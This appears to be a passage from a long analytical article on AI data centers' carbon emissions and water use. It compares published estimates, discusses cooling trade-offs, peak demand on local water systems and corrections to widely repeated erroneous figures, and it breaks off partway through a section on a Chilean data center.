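The choice between an average-mix and a marginal estimate can matter a lot when a utility postpones closing a coal plant because data centers have raised demand. The average-mix estimate spreads the plant's emissions over every customer, while the marginal estimate assigns the extra years of emissions to the data centers. 智通财经 reports that the IEA now expects governments in Southeast Asia to rely on coal longer than it previously forecast. It links the delay to demand from cooling and computing, but gives no figure for data centers' share.

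Worldwide, however, the IEA expects renewables, gas and nuclear power to meet all the growth in electricity demand to 2030 while the power sector's emissions fall, according to *IEA 2026 electricity report*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration. The growth in data centers can still cause emissions, because with less new demand, the same wind farms and nuclear plants could have replaced more coal.

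Emissions estimates also differ in how they treat clean-energy contracts. Technology companies signed about 40 percent of the world's corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, and data center companies' renewable contracts now cover the equivalent of almost half the sector's electricity use. Market-based estimates count these contracts as reducing emissions, while Xie and colleagues exclude them unless a plant physically supplies the site.

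Most estimates of total emissions also leave out making the chips and constructing the buildings, and these emissions are probably large during a boom. Alphabet's emissions in the category that covers mostly servers and buildings are more than half as large as those from its electricity when calculated at grid-average rates. Companies report all the emissions from making equipment in the year they buy it, rather than spreading them over the equipment's life, which raises the reported total in years of heavy construction.

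### Estimates of total emissions

The IEA expects data center emissions to double to about 350 million tons a year by 2035, or about 2 percent of emissions from the world's power sector. That implies roughly 175 million tons today. According to 智通财经, the November outlook projects that emissions will rise 70 percent by 2030, which would bring them to about 300 million tons. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use in these forecasts because the IEA expects cleaner grids.

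Two other studies from 2026 build their estimates site by site.

| | What it covers | Electricity | Emissions | Grams per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centers worldwide, 2025 | 485 TWh | About 175 million tons (implied) | 360 |
| Guidi and colleagues | 403 large US sites, May 2024 to April 2025 | 68 to 99 TWh | 37 to 54 million tons | 545 |
| Xie and colleagues | AI sites worldwide, 2024 | 57 TWh | 20.4 million tons | 357 |
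| Xie and colleagues | AI sites worldwide, 2030, current policies | 250 TWh | 68.7 million tons | 275 |

Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 hyperscale sites, the very large data centers that serve companies such as Google and Amazon. They checked the sites against satellite images and found an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts. Running at full power all year, the sites would use 141 TWh. Guidi and colleagues assume the sites draw between 48 and 70 percent of capacity, and their central case of 58 percent gives 82 TWh. They also assume each power plant in a grid region supplies the data centers there in proportion to its output. The sites do all kinds of computing, so these figures are not estimates for AI alone.

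The study estimates that electricity for these sites emits 545 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh, 48 percent more than the US average. That figure seems inconsistent with the study's own fuel mix, which is 38 percent gas and 15 percent coal, with nearly all the rest from nuclear and renewables. US coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams per kWh and gas plants a little over 400, so the mix should emit about 330 grams, slightly below the national average. Xie and colleagues use emission factors from the same federal database and estimate 374 grams for AI sites in the United States. At 330 to 374 grams, the study's central estimate of 82 TWh would mean about 27 to 31 million tons of emissions instead of 45 million. This problem does not affect the electricity estimate, which does not depend on the emission factors.

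Xie and colleagues use each site's reported power where they can find it and otherwise estimate it from the number of server racks, the floor area or the number of chips. For 2030, they add announced expansions, discounted for the chance that developers will not finish them, and apply forecasts of how clean each country's grid will be. They project that under current policies the sites' emissions will more than triple, from 20.4 million tons in 2024 to 68.7 million in 2030. Even if governments put their grids on a path to net zero by 2050, the sites' emissions would more than double by 2030, to 48.3 million tons.

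Estimated emissions from AI data centers for 2030 range from 60.8 to 73.9 million tons under current policies. This range understates the uncertainty. It accounts for uncertainty about how much power the sites draw and when they open, but it holds emission factors fixed and leaves out uncertainty about which sites count as AI. If AI sites used the IEA's figure of 465 TWh at the same emissions per kWh, they would emit about 128 million tons.

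Location has a large effect on emissions. In Oregon, Xie and colleagues expect AI sites to use nearly twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024 but emit about half as much, because the state's grid is getting cleaner quickly. Under current policies, they expect emissions to fall in only six of the 80 countries and US states they studied. In India, they expect AI sites to use 9.7 times as much electricity and emit 7.5 times as much.

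### Gas turbines at the data center

Many US developers plan to generate their own power, usually by burning gas, rather than wait years for a grid connection. Engineers call this behind-the-meter generation because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Xie and colleagues expect it to supply 20 percent of the electricity for US AI sites in 2030. Most of that power would come from simple-cycle turbines, which, unlike combined-cycle plants, do not use their hot exhaust to generate more electricity.

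With Texas's 2024 grid mix, the state's AI sites would emit about 17 million tons in 2030. Wind and solar power on the grid should reduce that to 10 million, but the planned on-site power plants would bring it back up to 16 million. In Tennessee, on-site gas raises the emissions of AI electricity from 330 to 512 grams per kWh.

On-site gas plants for data centers may not arrive on schedule. Xie and colleagues note that crews can install gas turbines within weeks, but the IEA reports that delivery can take about five years. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of US on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it uses, because AI workloads swing sharply from moment to moment. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants to be powering data centers by 2030,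 mostly in the United States.

On-site gas matters to the argument over consistency because it weakens a common defense of data centers, that their emissions will fall as the grid gets cleaner. That defense works for a site in Oregon that draws on the grid, but not for one in Texas that runs on its own turbines, unless the owner later switches to grid power. Xie and colleagues do not model such switches.

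### Growth beside cars, cooling and industry

Data centers are one of several reasons electricity use is rising. The IEA expects the world to use about 5,400 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. The TWh figures below for buildings, transport and industry are the IEA's percentages multiplied by that increase.

| Source of growth, 2025 to 2030 | Share of world growth | Approximate increase |
|---|---|---|
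| Homes, offices and other buildings, including data centers | 49 percent | 2,650 TWh |
| Data centers alone | Just under 10 percent | 465 TWh |
| Transport, mainly electric vehicles | Over 10 percent | Over 540 TWh |
| Industry, farming and other uses | Up to 41 percent | Up to 2,200 TWh |

Air conditioning, heat pumps and data centers together account for about 1,300 TWh, almost half the growth in electricity demand from buildings. Air conditioning and heat pumps make up more than 800 TWh of that. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), the release for its mid-year update, also attributes rising demand to industry, appliances, cooling, electric vehicles and data centers, and forecasts growth of 3.6 percent in 2026. The IEA expects a further 3.8 percent in 2027, according to a reprint titled *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*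 (2026).

The November outlook also predicts that cooling will drive 40 percent of the world's growth in useful energy over the next decade. Useful energy is the IEA's term for the cooling, heat or motion that people get from the energy they use. An air conditioner moves several units of heat for each unit of electricity it draws, so cooling's share of the growth in electricity use is much smaller. The 40 percent therefore can't be compared directly with data centers' 10 percent.

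The main sources of growth in electricity demand differ by country. China will add about 2,600 TWh, more than five times the growth of all the world's data centers. In India, cooling accounts for over a fifth of the expected increase of 570 TWh. In the European Union, electric vehicles account for more than 100 TWh of an increase of about 300 TWh. The United States is the only one of the four where data centers make up half the growth. Critics therefore have good grounds for calling data centers the main reason for rising electricity demand in the United States, but the same claim about the world as a whole is wrong.

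Growth in electricity use is also a poor measure of growth in emissions. An electric car uses electricity but saves gasoline, and a heat pump can replace a gas boiler. Most of the electricity a data center uses brings no such direct saving, so a TWh used for cars and a TWh used for AI can have quite different effects on the climate, even on the same grid.

### The rebound effect

Defenders of AI often cite its growing efficiency, and the IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centers still rose 50 percent in 2025. Many critics attribute this to the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it, offsetting some or all of the saving. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley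 Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as its engines became more efficient.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, argue that AI is likely to follow this pattern. They criticize a 2022 prediction by Google engineer David Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training AI models "will plateau, then shrink" as hardware and software improve. They argue that making models more efficient does not necessarily lower total use, because cheaper AI leads to new products and more users, which increase demand for hardware.

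Electricity use by US data centers stayed nearly flat through the 2010s even as the industry grew, because better cooling and busier servers offset the electricity needed for the extra work. The data center energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Eric Masanet pointed out in 2021 that similar alarms in the early 2000s had proved false. Efficiency gains can therefore keep up with demand for years, but they have since fallen behind, which is why electricity use has grown quickly. Patterson's prediction is harder to judge because it covered only training, and most AI electricity now goes to inference.

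The tenfold estimate is uncertain. The IEA cites research finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, and finds that leading chips do 30 to 40 percent more work per watt each year. Together, these gains multiply to a little under fourfold a year. The rest of a tenfold gain has to come from running the models more efficiently, for example by keeping servers busier, and much of the evidence for that comes from the companies.

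If the energy needed per task fell to a tenth, AI work, measured in tasks of a fixed size, must have grown 15-fold for total electricity use to rise 50 percent in a year. If it fell to a quarter, AI work must have grown sixfold. Over about the same period, AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue, so much of the growth probably came from heavier use per person, which can include agent sessions that each count as a great many small tasks.

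None of this shows that efficiency caused the growth. People may have used more AI because it became cheaper, or because the models became good enough to write software. Companies were also competing to build data centers, and at least 37 US states offered them tax incentives. Two hypothetical cases, both consistent with a 15-fold increase in work and a tenfold gain in efficiency, show why the totals aren't enough to identify the cause.

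| | Growth in work from other causes | Further growth because AI got cheaper | Energy use without the efficiency gain | Energy use with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3 times | 5 times | 3 times the starting level | 1.5 times |
| Case B | 1.25 times | 12 times | 1.25 times the starting level | 1.5 times |

Energy use rose 50 percent in both cases. In case A, efficiency cut it to half of what it would otherwise have been, although the rebound effect offset 44 percent of the potential saving. In case B, efficiency made energy use higher than it would otherwise have been, which is Jevons' paradox. The 50 percent increase alone therefore cannot show whether efficiency raised or lowered energy use.

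To separate the effect of lower prices from that of improved abilities, researchers would need to know how much more people use AI when its price falls and its abilities stay the same. A company could measure this by cutting the price of an unchanged model for some customers. Even then the causes overlap, because cheaper computation is part of what makes long reasoning and agents affordable. The IEA says efficiency fuels wider adoption and calls this Jevons' paradox, but its figures show the two rising together without isolating the cause. Its High Efficiency case, where better models and hardware reduce total electricity use, assumes the same demand for AI as the central forecast, so it leaves out any extra demand that the added efficiency would create.

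The rising total refutes the simpler claim, sometimes made by defenders, that efficiency gains alone will keep AI's electricity use from growing. It does not show that making AI more efficient is pointless or harmful, since in case A abandoning those improvements would have doubled consumption.

A rebound can also happen outside the data center. If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will travel, build and buy more. The IEA estimates that such growth could raise the world's energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. Data centers' 3 percent share of electricity in 2030 would be only about 0.7 percent of the energy that consumers and businesses use, because most of that energy is still fuel burned directly. The indirect effect could be larger than AI's own electricity use, though the estimate depends on forecasts of economic growth, which are much less certain than a count of servers.

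## Water use and local shortages

A ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount wherever a power plant emits it, so national and world totals are a sensible way to judge AI's emissions. The effect of using water depends on the place and the season. US data centers together account for less than 1 percent of the fresh water the country consumes, but a single new one can need more water than a small utility has to spare.

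### How evaporative cooling works

Masanet's (2026) review, *Estimating data center water use*, explains how three loops of fluid carry heat out of a conventional large data center. In the first loop, cool air or liquid absorbs heat from the servers and transfers it to a second loop, usually of water, which a chiller cools. The chiller works like a refrigerator, using an electric compressor to move heat from a cold side to a hot side. A third loop carries that heat outdoors to a cooling tower, where warm water sprays down through rising air. Part of the water evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the chiller.

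Nearly all the water loss in this design happens in the third loop. A company can truthfully advertise "closed-loop" cooling because the same liquid keeps circulating past its servers, even while a tower outside evaporates millions of gallons. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indiana data center that recirculates its cooling liquid but has still reserved 8 million gallons of water a day for hot weather. Filling the closed loops takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt site holds 0.5 to 1.5 million liters, about what three to eight US homes use indoors in a year.

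The alternative to a tower is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes of hot fluid, and nothing evaporates. As a rule of thumb, the air has to be about 5°C cooler than the fluid. According to Nautilus' *How Much of a Problem Is AI's Water Use*, Nvidia's latest AI chips can take cooling water as warm as 45°C (113°F). A dry cooler could then cool them without a chiller whenever the outside air is below about 40°C (104°F), as it is in most places for most of the year. Shaolei Ren, who co-wrote *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, cautions that some companies won't want to run their chips that hot because it can reduce performance, and that other servers in the same room may not tolerate the heat.

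### The choice between water and electricity

When the outside air is too warm for a dry cooler alone, an operator who wants to save water has to run chillers harder, which uses more electricity. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that water-cooled data centers use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. The gap can be much smaller over a whole year. In Nevada, a site that relies mainly on dry cooling had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher than a site of the same company that relies heavily on evaporation.

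Masanet gives the standard formula for a data center's water use, which shows both sides of this choice:

water = (server electricity × direct water per kWh) + (server electricity × PUE × water per kWh generated)

Li and colleagues used the same calculation for GPT-3's training. The first term is direct water and the second is indirect water.

Suppose a site's servers use a billion kWh a year, an average draw of about 114 megawatts. One large operator in Han and colleagues' data consumes 1.13 liters of water on site per kWh and has a PUE of 1.09. For the power plants, the example uses 1.95 liters per kWh, the average implied by Guidi and Dominici's (2026) study of 472 large US data centers, *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*. The dry-cooled version assumes no cooling water and 8 percent more electricity, about the middle of the Nevada range.

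| | Evaporative cooling | Dry cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 1,090 million kWh | 1,177 million kWh |
| Direct water | 1,130 million liters | 0 |
| Indirect water | 2,126 million liters | 2,295 million liters |
| Direct and indirect water | 3,256 million liters | 2,295 million liters |

Dry cooling eliminates the site's direct water use and cuts the total by 30 percent when indirect water is included. It raises consumption at the power plants by 170 million liters, far less than it saves on site. The larger drawback is the 87 million kWh of extra electricity, which adds 32,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year at the US average of about 370 grams per kWh. The operator in this example must therefore choose between using more water and emitting more carbon dioxide.

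Newer chips may make that choice easier. Gaster (2026) writes in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble*, a report from the think tank ITIF, that cooling with almost no direct water consumption now exists and costs only slightly more.

### Whether to count the power plant's water

Guidi and Dominici estimate that the 472 data centers they studied use 116 TWh of electricity a year. Cooling consumes 74 billion liters of water, and generating the electricity consumes another 226 billion, so including the water used for generation roughly quadruples the total.

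Much of the indirect figure is water that evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and analysts have to decide how much of that loss to assign to the electricity. One method counts all the evaporation. Another subtracts what would have evaporated before the dam existed, then divides the rest among the reservoir's uses, such as irrigation and flood control. Masanet shows that, for the same US reservoirs, the choice of method can change the result from 84 liters per kWh to 4.32. Guidi and Dominici use 8 liters per kWh. If they assign no evaporation to hydropower, their indirect total falls from 226 to 128 billion liters.

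Jonathan Koomey, a co-author of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's work on data center water, would leave out indirect water. In an article that Undark republished from *WIRED*, Koomey says that people don't usually count it for other industries. If a factory's water figure covers only what comes through its own pipes, while a data center's figure also covers the power plants that supply it, the data center will look several times worse even if both use the same amount of water directly and indirectly. Han and colleagues add that power plants mostly use water that isn't fit to drink, so indirect use rarely competes with a town's supply.

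Others reply that indirect water use is too large to ignore. The OECD says it makes up 80 percent or more of the total in many regions. Guidi and Dominici argue that heavy direct use coincides with scarce water mainly in western and south-central river basins, while indirect use is concentrated in a few grid regions, often in the East. Three of the 24 grid operators that serve the sites account for 59 percent of the indirect use. A review of cooling permits in Virginia would miss most of the water that power plants consume to supply the state's data centers. In Latitude Media's *Data centers’ hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, Kirsten James of Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors, says that a lot of the electricity comes from areas exposed to water stress and drought.

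Koomey's objection is sound for comparisons between industries, which should count indirect water for both or for neither. It is weaker when a regulator is deciding whether to approve a data center and how to supply its power. An on-site figure alone would give the dry-cooled site in the example a perfect score, even though power plants consumed 2.3 billion liters to generate its electricity. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, Koomey's comparison of the largest operators, covers only on-site water. Amazon Web Services, which has the lowest water figure in the comparison, paid for the paper, though the authors say they kept full editorial independence. The paper also plots each company's PUE beside its water use, which would help readers spot an operator that saved water by using much more electricity for cooling.

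### Why estimates for 2030 differ so much

Masanet puts high and low assumptions from published work into the same formula to show how far apart two estimates can be. The table gives his electricity, water and PUE assumptions for all US data centers in 2030, along with the totals the formula produces.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Server electricity | 295 TWh | 612 TWh |
| Direct water per kWh | 0.22 liters | 2.5 liters |
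| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 |
| Water per kWh generated | 1.11 liters | 7.6 liters |
| Direct water | 65 billion liters | 1,530 billion liters |
| Indirect water | 341 billion liters | 8,140 billion liters |
| Total | About 400 billion liters | About 9,700 billion liters |

The totals differ about 24-fold, and disagreement about AI's growth explains only a factor of two. The rest comes from assumptions, some very old, about cooling and power plants. One projection to 2030 uses a figure for power-plant water that traces back through a chain of studies to data from 1995 to 2000. Leaving out indirect water, as Koomey suggests, would not narrow the range, since the direct estimates also differ more than 20-fold.

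The review covers 31 studies and proposes 14 good practices. Analysts should say whether they mean withdrawal or consumption, report direct and indirect water separately, and use cooling and power-plant figures that match the place and year. They should also explain how they treat reservoirs, which 85 percent of the studies with indirect estimates failed to do. Readers can use the same list to check a number before repeating it.

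Writers often confuse the water a data center withdraws with the water it consumes. *Position* (2026), a paper on the footprint of open-source AI, reports that Google's site in Council Bluffs, Iowa, consumed 1.3 billion gallons in 2024. Undark reports that the Google data center with the highest water consumption, also in Iowa, consumed 2.7 million gallons a day that year, or about 1 billion in total. If they are the same site, the larger figure is probably the withdrawal, because data centers typically evaporate about three quarters of the water they take in.

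### The national share

Andy Masley's *The AI water issue is fake* is the best-known argument that AI uses too little water to worry about. Masley runs an organization in Washington, D.C., for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also found the thousandfold error in a widely read figure for a Google site in Chile. He starts from an estimate that US data centers used 200 to 250 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, roughly 0.2 percent of the about 132 billion gallons the country consumes daily.

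That 0.2 percent covers all data centers, not only those that run AI. It includes the water used for on-site cooling and the water that power plants consume to supply the data centers with electricity, but not the water used to make chips. Masley assumes that AI accounts for a fifth of the 0.2 percent.

| US data centers, 2023 | Million gallons a day | Share of US freshwater consumption |
|---|---|---|
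| Cooling on site | 50 | 0.04 percent |
| Cooling and electricity, Masley | 200 to 250 | 0.15 to 0.19 percent |
| AI's part of Masley's total | 40 to 50 | 0.03 to 0.04 percent |
| Cooling and electricity, Lawrence Berkeley | About 625 | 0.47 percent |

The last row uses the laboratory's estimate of 17 billion gallons of direct consumption in 2023 and the 211 billion gallons of indirect consumption given in Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). Masley's total implies about a third as much indirect consumption. Reservoir evaporation probably explains much of the gap, because the laboratory assumes 4.35 liters of water per kWh, while estimates that assign no reservoir evaporation to electricity are about 1.1 liters.

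Masley's conclusion still holds at the higher figure, since half a percent of national consumption is small. It also holds for individual users. He estimates that a typical chatbot prompt uses about 2 milliliters of water, including the power plant's share, and that an average American's total water footprint is 1,600 liters a day, most of it from food. Even someone whose agents use 3 kWh a day would account for only about 9 liters at the rates in the evaporative example. Heavy agent use therefore barely changes a person's water footprint, although it can noticeably raise their electricity footprint.

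One of Masley's comparisons is less sound. Farming accounts for most of the country's water consumption, but farms generally don't use municipal water, whereas the Water Foundation says that municipal systems supply 97 percent of data centers' water. Masley accepts that this matters to critics and calculates that the 50 million gallons data centers use on site each day are 0.13 percent of the 40 billion that public systems supply. But this compares water that evaporates with water that mostly returns as wastewater. Han and colleagues report that users of public systems consume only about 12 percent of what they take. Data centers' share of that consumption was about 1 percent in 2023. Han and colleagues expect it to reach 4 to 7 percent by 2030 if the industry uses as much water per kWh as it did in 2024, and perhaps half that if it becomes much more efficient.

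Researchers make the same kind of mistake in the other direction. Guidi and Dominici compare their figure of 300 billion liters to the residential consumption of a metropolitan area of 2 to 3 million people. That works out to 270 to 410 liters per person per day, which looks like the amount of water supplied to homes. Homes consume only 5 to 15 percent of that water, so a fair comparison would involve roughly ten times as many people. Masanet found that only 7 of the 18 studies that made such comparisons compared reasonably similar quantities and gave a source.

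### Peak demand on a town's water system

Data centers can use a small share of the nation's water and still strain an aquifer in a dry year or a town's pumps on the hottest day of summer. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told *WIRED* that data center water is "not a nationwide crisis" in the near term but will be a big problem in places where water is already short. Koomey, who would leave out indirect water, agrees that each project needs its own assessment and that nobody can rule out water problems in advance. You's group calculates that building in places with less drought and more wind and solar power, along with other measures, could cut AI's future water footprint by up to 86 percent. He suggests Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota over Arizona and New Mexico.

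Han and colleagues argue that the most difficult local problem is peak demand, which annual totals don't show. Water utilities have to build treatment plants, pumps and pipes for their busiest day, so they plan with a peaking factor, the highest daily use divided by the average. This factor is usually 1.5 to 2.5 for homes and offices. It is typically 3 to 10 for data centers, because many of them cool with dry air for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather. A planned AI data center in Wisconsin would use 23,000 gallons on an average day, but the requested daily limit is 700,000.

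Designs that save water over the year can still leave peak daily demand almost as high. A 100-megawatt site with evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day of reserved capacity, and more in hot climates. In the latest national survey, from 2006, the average US water system had only about 0.7 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. Han and colleagues argue that conditions are probably similar or tighter now. They estimate that US data centers could need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity by 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million.

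These peaking factors rest on a small number of sites. For an Iowa data center, Han and colleagues calculated a factor of 4.3 from monthly bills, then multiplied it by a standard allowance of 1.5 to estimate use on the busiest day. Companies also tend to reserve more water than they use. The measured evidence still supports the main point. In one Virginia service area, the data centers' combined use reached ten times its average in 2024. West Des Moines Water Works in Iowa said in 2022 that it would consider new data centers only if they could significantly reduce their peak use.

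The peaks also weaken one of Masley's replies to critics. He argues that a large new customer usually helps a water system because its payments spread the fixed costs and fund upgrades. That works for a customer who buys a lot of water all year. At the average commercial price he cites, $5.56 per thousand gallons, the Wisconsin site would pay about $47,000 a year for its water. Han and colleagues estimate that the capacity it wants to reserve is worth roughly $7 million to $28 million. Ordinary water bills would not cover that, so the effect on other customers depends on whether the company pays for the capacity itself. Some companies do. Han and colleagues describe a developer in Wisconsin that is paying over $100 million for upgrades and a company that pledged up to $400 million in Louisiana.

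### A strained county and an unstrained one

Newton County, Georgia, is one place where the water supply is under strain. In 2025 a data center project there requested about 6 million gallons a day, more than the existing system could provide. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority said. Unless it found outside funding, the county expected upgrades for industrial demand and future growth to raise water rates by 33 percent over two years, compared with the usual increase of about 2 percent a year.

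Masley accepts that data centers are contributing to higher water costs in Newton County, the only place where he has found this. He points out that Meta's existing data center uses about 2 percent of the county's water and that a planned Rivian car factory will use more. Both are fair reasons not to blame AI alone. But the new project is still a problem for the county, because the water requested for it comes on top of everything the system already supplies.

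Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, is much drier and has many more data centers, but they have not strained its water supply so far. Masley cites an estimate that all of Arizona's data centers used 905 million gallons in 2025, or about 2.5 million gallons a day. Maricopa County uses 2.13 billion gallons a day for all purposes, so even if all of those data centers were in the county, they would account for only 0.12 percent of its use. Han and colleagues estimate a peaking factor of about 2.2 for one Phoenix data center with cooling towers. If the same factor applied to all of Arizona's data centers, their peak use would be 5.5 million gallons a day, still under 0.3 percent of the county's average use.

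The one request in Newton County was larger than the likely summer peak of all Arizona's data centers. Maricopa could absorb this demand, despite lying in a desert, because its water system is so large. A map of drought risk would have ranked the two counties the wrong way round, so choosing sites by climate, as You recommends, should be combined with checks on pipes and treatment plants. Maricopa's low share may not last, because the county imports water from far away and its data centers are multiplying.

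Masley uses Phoenix to accuse critics of inconsistency. He argues that someone can consistently hold that a large city should not exist in a desert, but not that Phoenix should exist with low water bills while every industry that uses water stays out. This argument works against critics who object to any industrial water use, but not against those who would apply the same limit on peak demand to a data center, a car factory and a bottling plant.

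### Whether efficiency is the right goal

Better cooling and careful siting could meet much of the objection that data centers use scarce water. Sameer Shah rejects this approach in *Improving “water efficiency” of data centres is a red herring*, an October 2026 Water Alternatives post based on a journal article he co-wrote. He argues that people who fight a data center over water are often fighting the wider changes it would bring, such as greater inequality, risks to public health and a loss of control over their community's future. Counting liters turns the dispute into an engineering problem. Companies can then present efficient cooling as the solution and use it to justify building faster without answering the other objections.

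Some evidence supports his reading of the opposition. In Axios' *Water joins energy as top AI flashpoint*, Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy center at Arizona State University, calls concern about water largely a "substitute" for concern about a fast-growing industry. But a Gallup poll in May 2026 found that roughly 70 percent of Americans would oppose a data center in their community, and that they gave equal weight to water and energy as their top concerns. The poll doesn't show how many opponents would accept a data center that used no water.

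The best answer to Shah is that opposition and shortage are separate problems. Efficient cooling may not win over a resident who objects to AI's effect on jobs, but it can keep a water system from running short on a hot day. Han and colleagues project that cutting water use per kWh by 10 percent a year would more than halve the new water capacity that data centers need by 2030, to between 227 and 604 million gallons a day. Gaster argues that the technology and policy tools already exist and that states mainly lack coordination, specific rules and common measurements.

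Shah is right to be wary of using efficiency to justify building more, because even the optimistic projection shows a large increase in demand. Han and colleagues suggest limiting that increase more directly with a target they call "Pipe Neutral". A company would offset the peak capacity it takes up, so that the community keeps its spare capacity for other uses. A town could apply that rule to any large water user. Residents who still opposed a data center that met it would need a reason other than the strain on the town's water system.

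## Wrong figures, corrections and missing company data

Some of the most widely repeated figures about computing's environmental footprint were at least about 90 times too high. One equated the emissions from training an AI model with those of five cars. Another claimed that a data center in Chile used a thousand times as much water as the people living around it. A 2019 study claimed that half an hour of Netflix caused the same emissions as driving four miles, and news outlets around the world repeated it. The IEA later calculated that this figure was about 90 times too high, as Transformer's *We're getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong* recounts. Critics of AI made or spread many of these errors, but companies share the blame because they withhold data that would have prevented some of them. The missing data also lets defenders of AI produce estimates that are too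 low.

### The five-cars estimate

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated the emissions from training several language models of the time. All three worked at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Their paper gives these figures in pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent:

| Activity | Pounds |
|---|---|
| Training the large version of Transformer, a translation model | 192 |
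| Training BERT, a Google language model | 1,438 |
| Driving a car for its lifetime, including its manufacture | 126,000 |
| Searching for a better Transformer design | 626,155 |

The last figure, equal to 284 metric tons, is the source of the "five cars" comparison. It covers a neural architecture search, not the training of one model. In this automated process, Google researchers tried about 15,000 variants of the Transformer to find a better design. They published the number of training steps in the search, 979 million, but not the energy it used.

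Strubell and colleagues therefore had to estimate the energy. They calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, drawing about 1.5 kilowatts. They assumed an average data center, with a PUE of 1.58, and the average US grid:

274,120 hours × 1.515 kW × 1.58 = 656,000 kWh

656,000 kWh × 0.954 pounds per kWh = 626,000 pounds

Two years later, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, put the search's actual emissions at 3.2 tons, 88 times less. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search. They checked four of the 2019 assumptions against what Google had done:

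| Assumption in 2019 | What Google did | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every variant trained at full size | Tested variants of a smaller model, with an eighth as much text per step | 18.7 times too high |
| Nvidia P100 chips | Used its own TPU v2 chips | 3.3 times too high |
| PUE of 1.58 | Used a building with a PUE of 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Average US grid | Used the grid in Georgia | Almost none |

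Only the first of these was a misreading of Google's work. Strubell and colleagues said they were modeling P100 chips in an average building, and an ordinary organization that ran the same search under those conditions would have emitted about 15 tons. Patterson and colleagues accept some responsibility for the misreading, because the original Google paper scattered the necessary details across several subsections.

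Strubell and colleagues could have come close to the right answer if Google had published one number, the power draw of its own chips. Their 2019 paper also lists the search's running time on those chips, 32,623 hours, but leaves the emissions blank because the power draw was not public. Patterson and colleagues measured it at 208 watts. With that number, the 2019 formula gives about 4.6 tons, even assuming an average building and an average grid.

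### How the estimate spread

Many readers then made a second error by treating the search's emissions as typical of training a model. This was an easy mistake because the 2019 paper's summary table lists the search under the heading "Training one model". *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025), which Strubell co-wrote, says that one of the 2019 paper's authors posted the table on Twitter, where journalists picked it up. The headline of Karen Hao's article for *MIT Technology Review* attributed the five cars' worth of emissions to training a single model.

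The second error was far larger than the first. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) report in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* that training the improved model found by the search emitted 2.4 kilograms, about 120,000 times less than five cars. By then, more than 1,000 papers had cited the 2019 study. Patterson and colleagues call its faulty estimates understandable because outsiders had no access to Google's internal information.

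Transformer misreports the correction when it says that the 2019 study overestimated the emissions from training BERT by a factor of 88. That factor applies only to the architecture search. The BERT figure was a separate estimate of 1,438 pounds, somewhat less than one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco.

People kept repeating the five-car comparison for years after the correction. Masley reports that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on AI ethics with over 13,600 citations, relied heavily on the 2019 numbers, and that the website Earth.Org used the old figure again in November 2025. He also says that Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher who co-wrote the correction, publicly asked Strubell to stop citing the figure. *Misinformation by Omission* explains at length why the search doesn't represent AI training in general, but it repeats the 284-ton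 figure without mentioning that the figure in Google's own records was 3.2 tons.

Luccioni and colleagues are right that the largest models later emitted more. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 emitted an estimated 552 tons in 2020. Google reports 1,248 tons for its Gemma models, and Meta reports 11,390 tons for its Llama 3 family, about 200 cars by the 2019 paper's measure. "Five cars" was therefore much too high for an ordinary model in 2019 and soon became too low for the largest ones.

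Masley answers that this doesn't vindicate the early critics, because hundreds of millions of people use the new models and each user's share of the training emissions is small. That is a good reply to someone who uses the figure to criticize personal chatbot use, but it doesn't address the industry's total emissions. A critic who wants to cite the emissions from training a large model can use Meta's published number instead of the old estimate.

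### The data center in Chile

Hao's book *Empire of AI* contains a larger error about a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. Local activists had found in Google's environmental filing that the site could use 169 liters of drinking water per second. Hao wrote that this was over a thousand times what the whole population of Cerrillos consumed.

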